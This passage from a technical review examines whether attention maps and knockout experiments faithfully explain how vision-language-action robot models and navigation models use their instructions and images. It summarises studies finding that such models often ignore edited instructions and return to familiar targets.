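π0.5 clearly needs the images while it generates an action. It hardly needs to attend to the instruction at that point, which could suggest that it ignores what people tell it. The Goal suite shows that this would be too simple. In π0.5, the image patches and the words attend to each other before action generation starts, so the vectors at the image patches can already carry the instruction. When Shi and colleagues blocked that exchange as well as the text, success on Goal fell to 10.5%, about what a robot would score if it always did the same one of the ten tasks.

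So the instruction does affect the robot's movements in Goal, mainly through the image tokens. The attention map over the image can't show this, because the tokens under a bright patch on the stove may carry the words "turn on the stove" as well as the stove's position.

On LIBERO-10, by contrast, π0.5 still succeeded in 71.5% of trials with both routes blocked, even though the instruction could then reach the movements only indirectly, through marker tokens such as the one that opens the text. In most of these tasks, the scene alone seems to be enough to determine what the robot should do.

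OpenVLA's score of 0% without text doesn't prove that it follows its instructions. The blocked text included the fixed question as well as the instruction. The text also comes after the images, so its tokens can carry visual information, which the knockout removes too.

### Could the knockouts simply break the network?

π0.5 never had to act without its image tokens during training. It might fail in a knockout because the computation has become unfamiliar, and not because it lacks any particular information. Jain and Wallace's critics made a similar objection to swapped attention weights.

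Shi and colleagues respond with a control in which they blocked tokens that should not matter. Averaged over the four suites, blocking the instruction during action generation lowered π0.5's score by just 1.3 percentage points, and blocking a newline lowered OpenVLA's by 0.4. Blocking the images lowered π0.5's score by 95.9 points, and blocking the prompt lowered OpenVLA's by 70.5. Blocking tokens is therefore harmless in itself, but a newline is one token and an image is hundreds, so the control doesn't show that a model could cope with losing an equally large amount of irrelevant input.

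Some other results suggest that disruption does matter. When the researchers blocked only π0.5's opening marker and newline, success on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.5% to 57.5%, although neither token is part of the instruction. The opening marker is an attention sink that received about 28–45% of the attention from various groups of tokens. Removing a token with 40% of the weight makes the remaining weights 1.67 times as large. This disruption probably accounts for much of the fall to 39% when all the text was blocked, since success was still 86% when only the instruction was blocked.

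Blocking the exchange between images and instruction reduced success on LIBERO-10 to 0%, but also blocking the text during action generation brought success back to 71.5%. The second block can't have supplied missing information, so the text vectors formed without the images must have been harming the robot's performance.

This objection matters more when a knockout makes the robot fail than when the robot still succeeds. A robot that completes its task after a knockout evidently didn't need the blocked attention, even if the knockout made its computation abnormal. The evidence that π0.5 can act without attending to the instruction is therefore stronger than the knockout evidence that it needs images, though the masking test independently supports the need for images. Shi and colleagues say that a knockout shows only what is necessary under that particular intervention, and they leave activation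 patching to later work.

### Edited instructions and familiar places

Shi and colleagues also replaced objects in the instructions for LIBERO-10. The table shows six of their seven edits.

| Original object | Replacement | Success, original instruction | Success, edited instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce | Ketchup | 55% | 60% |
| Butter | Milk | 100% | 90% |
| White mug | Red mug | 75% | 100% |
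| Moka pot | Frying pan | 75% | 30% |
| Black bowl | White bottle | 90% | 30% |
| Book | Mug | 90% | 30% |

They conclude that text has limited influence and that the robot often continues with the original task. The top three rows fit this conclusion if success means completing the original task, as their discussion implies. However, they don't specify which task counted as success or which model they tested. The lower rows show that some edits disrupted the robot, but not whether it then went for the new object.

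A robot can attend to the right object and still ignore the instruction. If the white mug was always the object to move in a certain scene, the robot may choose it out of habit, regardless of the request. It still needs to see exactly where the mug is to grasp it, so a bright patch on the mug in the attention map may correctly show what input guided the gripper. The map would be misleading about the goal, however, if readers took the patch as evidence that the robot was following the instruction.

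In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed the salad dressing that a robot was supposed to pick up, and the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with a string of meaningless letters, the robot followed nearly the same path as before.

In a related test of six models, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) swapped the requested object with another one and left the instruction unchanged. Five of the models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old place, where the other object now stood. π0.5 usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. When the instruction was changed, π0.5 and its predecessor π0 moved the arm to where the newly named object had been during training, not to where it was in the current image. These two models therefore do not entirely ignore the instruction, because its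 words can select a memorised place.

Attention can also lag behind a change of instruction. *DeRail* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, by changing the instruction while keeping the image and the robot's position fixed. Attention in the last layer remained prominent around the gripper and the previous target, and the further the robot had got with its task, the less a new instruction moved the attention. The test was fairly small, with only one trajectory per task.

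*Heed* (2026) relays an explanation for why imitation doesn't correct the problem. Each demonstration has a single instruction, and once the robot has visibly started a task, the images show which task it is. The instruction then no longer helps the model predict the next movement, so training doesn't push the model to keep using it. *Heed* proposes a reward for following the instruction, which could do so.

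### A target that the network encodes but doesn't pursue

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of the edited-instruction test in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept the scene fixed, asked for a different object that was visible and within reach, and recorded which object the robot went for. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7, and two models that also learn to predict future images, FastWAM and LingBot-VA.

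| Model and setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that π0.5 goes to the familiar place of whichever object the instruction names. The two studies may have used differently trained versions of π0.5, or the familiar places of different objects may be close together.

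The models still encoded the new instruction. Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors at the instruction words in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly. But a vector at the words "BBQ sauce" could easily reveal that the words were "BBQ sauce". The probes show that the object's name is encoded at its own position, but they don't show that this information reaches the part of the network that chooses a movement.

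To estimate how much the instruction contributes there, Jiang and colleagues extended Kobayashi and colleagues' idea of measuring weighted value vectors instead of weights alone. For action token $i$ and source token $j$, they computed

$$e_{ij} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} A^{\ell h}_{ij}\, v^{\ell h}_j W^{\ell h} \qquad\qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert e_{ij} \rVert}{\sum_{k} \lVert e_{ik} \rVert}$$

where $A^{\ell h}_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, $v^{\ell h}_j$ is the value vector and $W^{\ell h}$ is the head's output matrix. Adding up $s_{ij}$ over the instruction tokens gives the instruction's share of everything the action tokens receive.

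| Setting | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 25.6–27.9% | 18.5–23.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (simulated two-armed robot) | about 1.7% | about 12% |
| Real robot | 9.7% | 13.5% |

Jiang and colleagues call these contributions weak because images or the robot's own state contribute more. But a quarter of the total isn't negligible, and choosing among six objects shouldn't require much information. The measure also counts any part of the instruction that arrives through image tokens as a contribution from the images, and Shi and colleagues' knockouts suggest that this is the main route in π0.5. Vectors from different layers can also cancel when summed, even if each affected the computation when it arrived.

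Jiang and colleagues' own results suggest that the instruction's share of attention is a poor guide to how much the instruction matters. When they replaced π0.5's instruction with a random sentence, success on RoboTwin fell from 72.8% to 48.9%, although the instruction's share there was only about 1.7%. On LIBERO's long tasks, where the instruction's share was at least 25.6%, success fell only from 92.4% to 78.6%. The largest fall was on LIBERO's Goal tasks, from 98.0% to 11.7%, which agrees closely with the knockouts.

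Jiang and colleagues changed π0.5's instruction from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the words for the new target stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then grasped. Anyone comparing the attention map with the instruction would have had reason to stop the arm. Jiang and colleagues present this as one representative case and don't claim that the attention caused the mistake.

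They also compared π0.5's instruction vectors before and after it was trained on the LIBERO tasks. Before this training, vectors tended to be similar when the instructions requested the same object. Afterwards, vectors in the middle layers tended to be similar when they came from the same scene, even if the instructions named different objects. We would expect this change if each training scene nearly always came with the same task, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether it causes the model to ignore the instruction.

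Language can still affect the movements. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered instructions for 10,000 moments from LIBERO-10 demonstrations and used activation patching to find where the changes affected the action expert. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted fairly little when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, but strongly when the instruction was empty or "left" was changed to "right". Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so their results show that the words influenced the movement, but not that the robot interpreted them correctly.

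The study also compared patching with a gradient-based estimate that takes less compute. The two correlated at 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5. Someone who had validated the estimate only on GR00T N1.7 could have been badly misled by it on π0.5.

### Landmarks in robot navigation

Navigation instructions often name landmarks, as in "turn left at the piano". In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) collected 7,228 moments in simulated buildings when the instruction referred to a landmark, and marked that landmark in the camera images. They tested whether eight navigation models attended to the landmark and whether attention to it was associated with acceptable actions.

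They made three maps for each model, from the attention weights, from the gradients and from the two multiplied together. A map counted as localising the landmark if it put more weight there than on at least about 95% of same-shaped areas elsewhere in the image. With $V = 1$ for a localised landmark and $A = 1$ for an acceptable action, they calculated

$$\text{RD} = P(V = 1 \mid A = 1) - P(V = 1 \mid A = 0)$$

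If a map is on the landmark in 42% of moments with acceptable actions and 40% of the others, RD is 0.02.

The maps found the landmark in 11.4% to 65.4% of cases, more than the 5% or so expected by chance. But whether a map found the landmark was almost unrelated to whether the action was acceptable. Across Sun and colleagues' 60 comparisons, which covered current images, past images or both, RD ranged only from −0.049 to 0.046. Only two comparisons showed a statistically significant positive link, both using gradients in a model called StreamVLN. In two other models, attention over past images was significantly more likely to be on the landmark when the action was wrong. The sign of RD could also depend on the choice of map, as in Uni-NaVid, where it was positive for gradients and negative for the other two.

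A map can still be faithful when the link is weak, since a model can depend on the piano and still turn the wrong way. Sun and colleagues therefore also replaced the landmark's pixels with the average colour of the rest of the image, and separately did the same to an area of the same shape elsewhere. The landmark edit changed the output significantly more than the other edit in only 6 of 23 configurations, although blanking the whole image had an effect in all 23.

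They then checked whether the landmark edit mattered more when the combined map of attention and gradients favoured the landmark. The rank correlations were all positive but tiny, with a median of 0.047 and a maximum of 0.182. They caution that the edit can leave the landmark's outline visible and that the comparison area might also matter. Some landmarks may also be irrelevant to the next step, for example when the piano is at the far end of a corridor. These problems could hide a stronger relationship, but the results do not support the idea that a well-placed map means a correct action.

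*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) studied four navigation models using a version of the masking score from the robot-arm experiments. At 200 decision points, people marked the parts of the image that mattered for the next move. Between 48% and 66% of the highest-scoring 1% of pixels fell inside the marked areas, compared with 42% to 52% for a gradient method. This comparison measures plausibility more than faithfulness, and the study did not test attention weights.

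Makowski and colleagues found that an input's effect on the next move can be a poor guide to its effect over a whole route. When they blurred past images, CorrectNav's predicted moves changed considerably, while AwareVLN's were less sensitive. Yet with 90% of the past images blurred, AwareVLN's success rate fell further, from 58.2% to 15.7%, while CorrectNav's fell from 56.0% to 35.8%. They see no apparent correlation between sensitivity and success, and suggest that a robot's ability to recover by using its other inputs matters more. They tested only four models, though, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.
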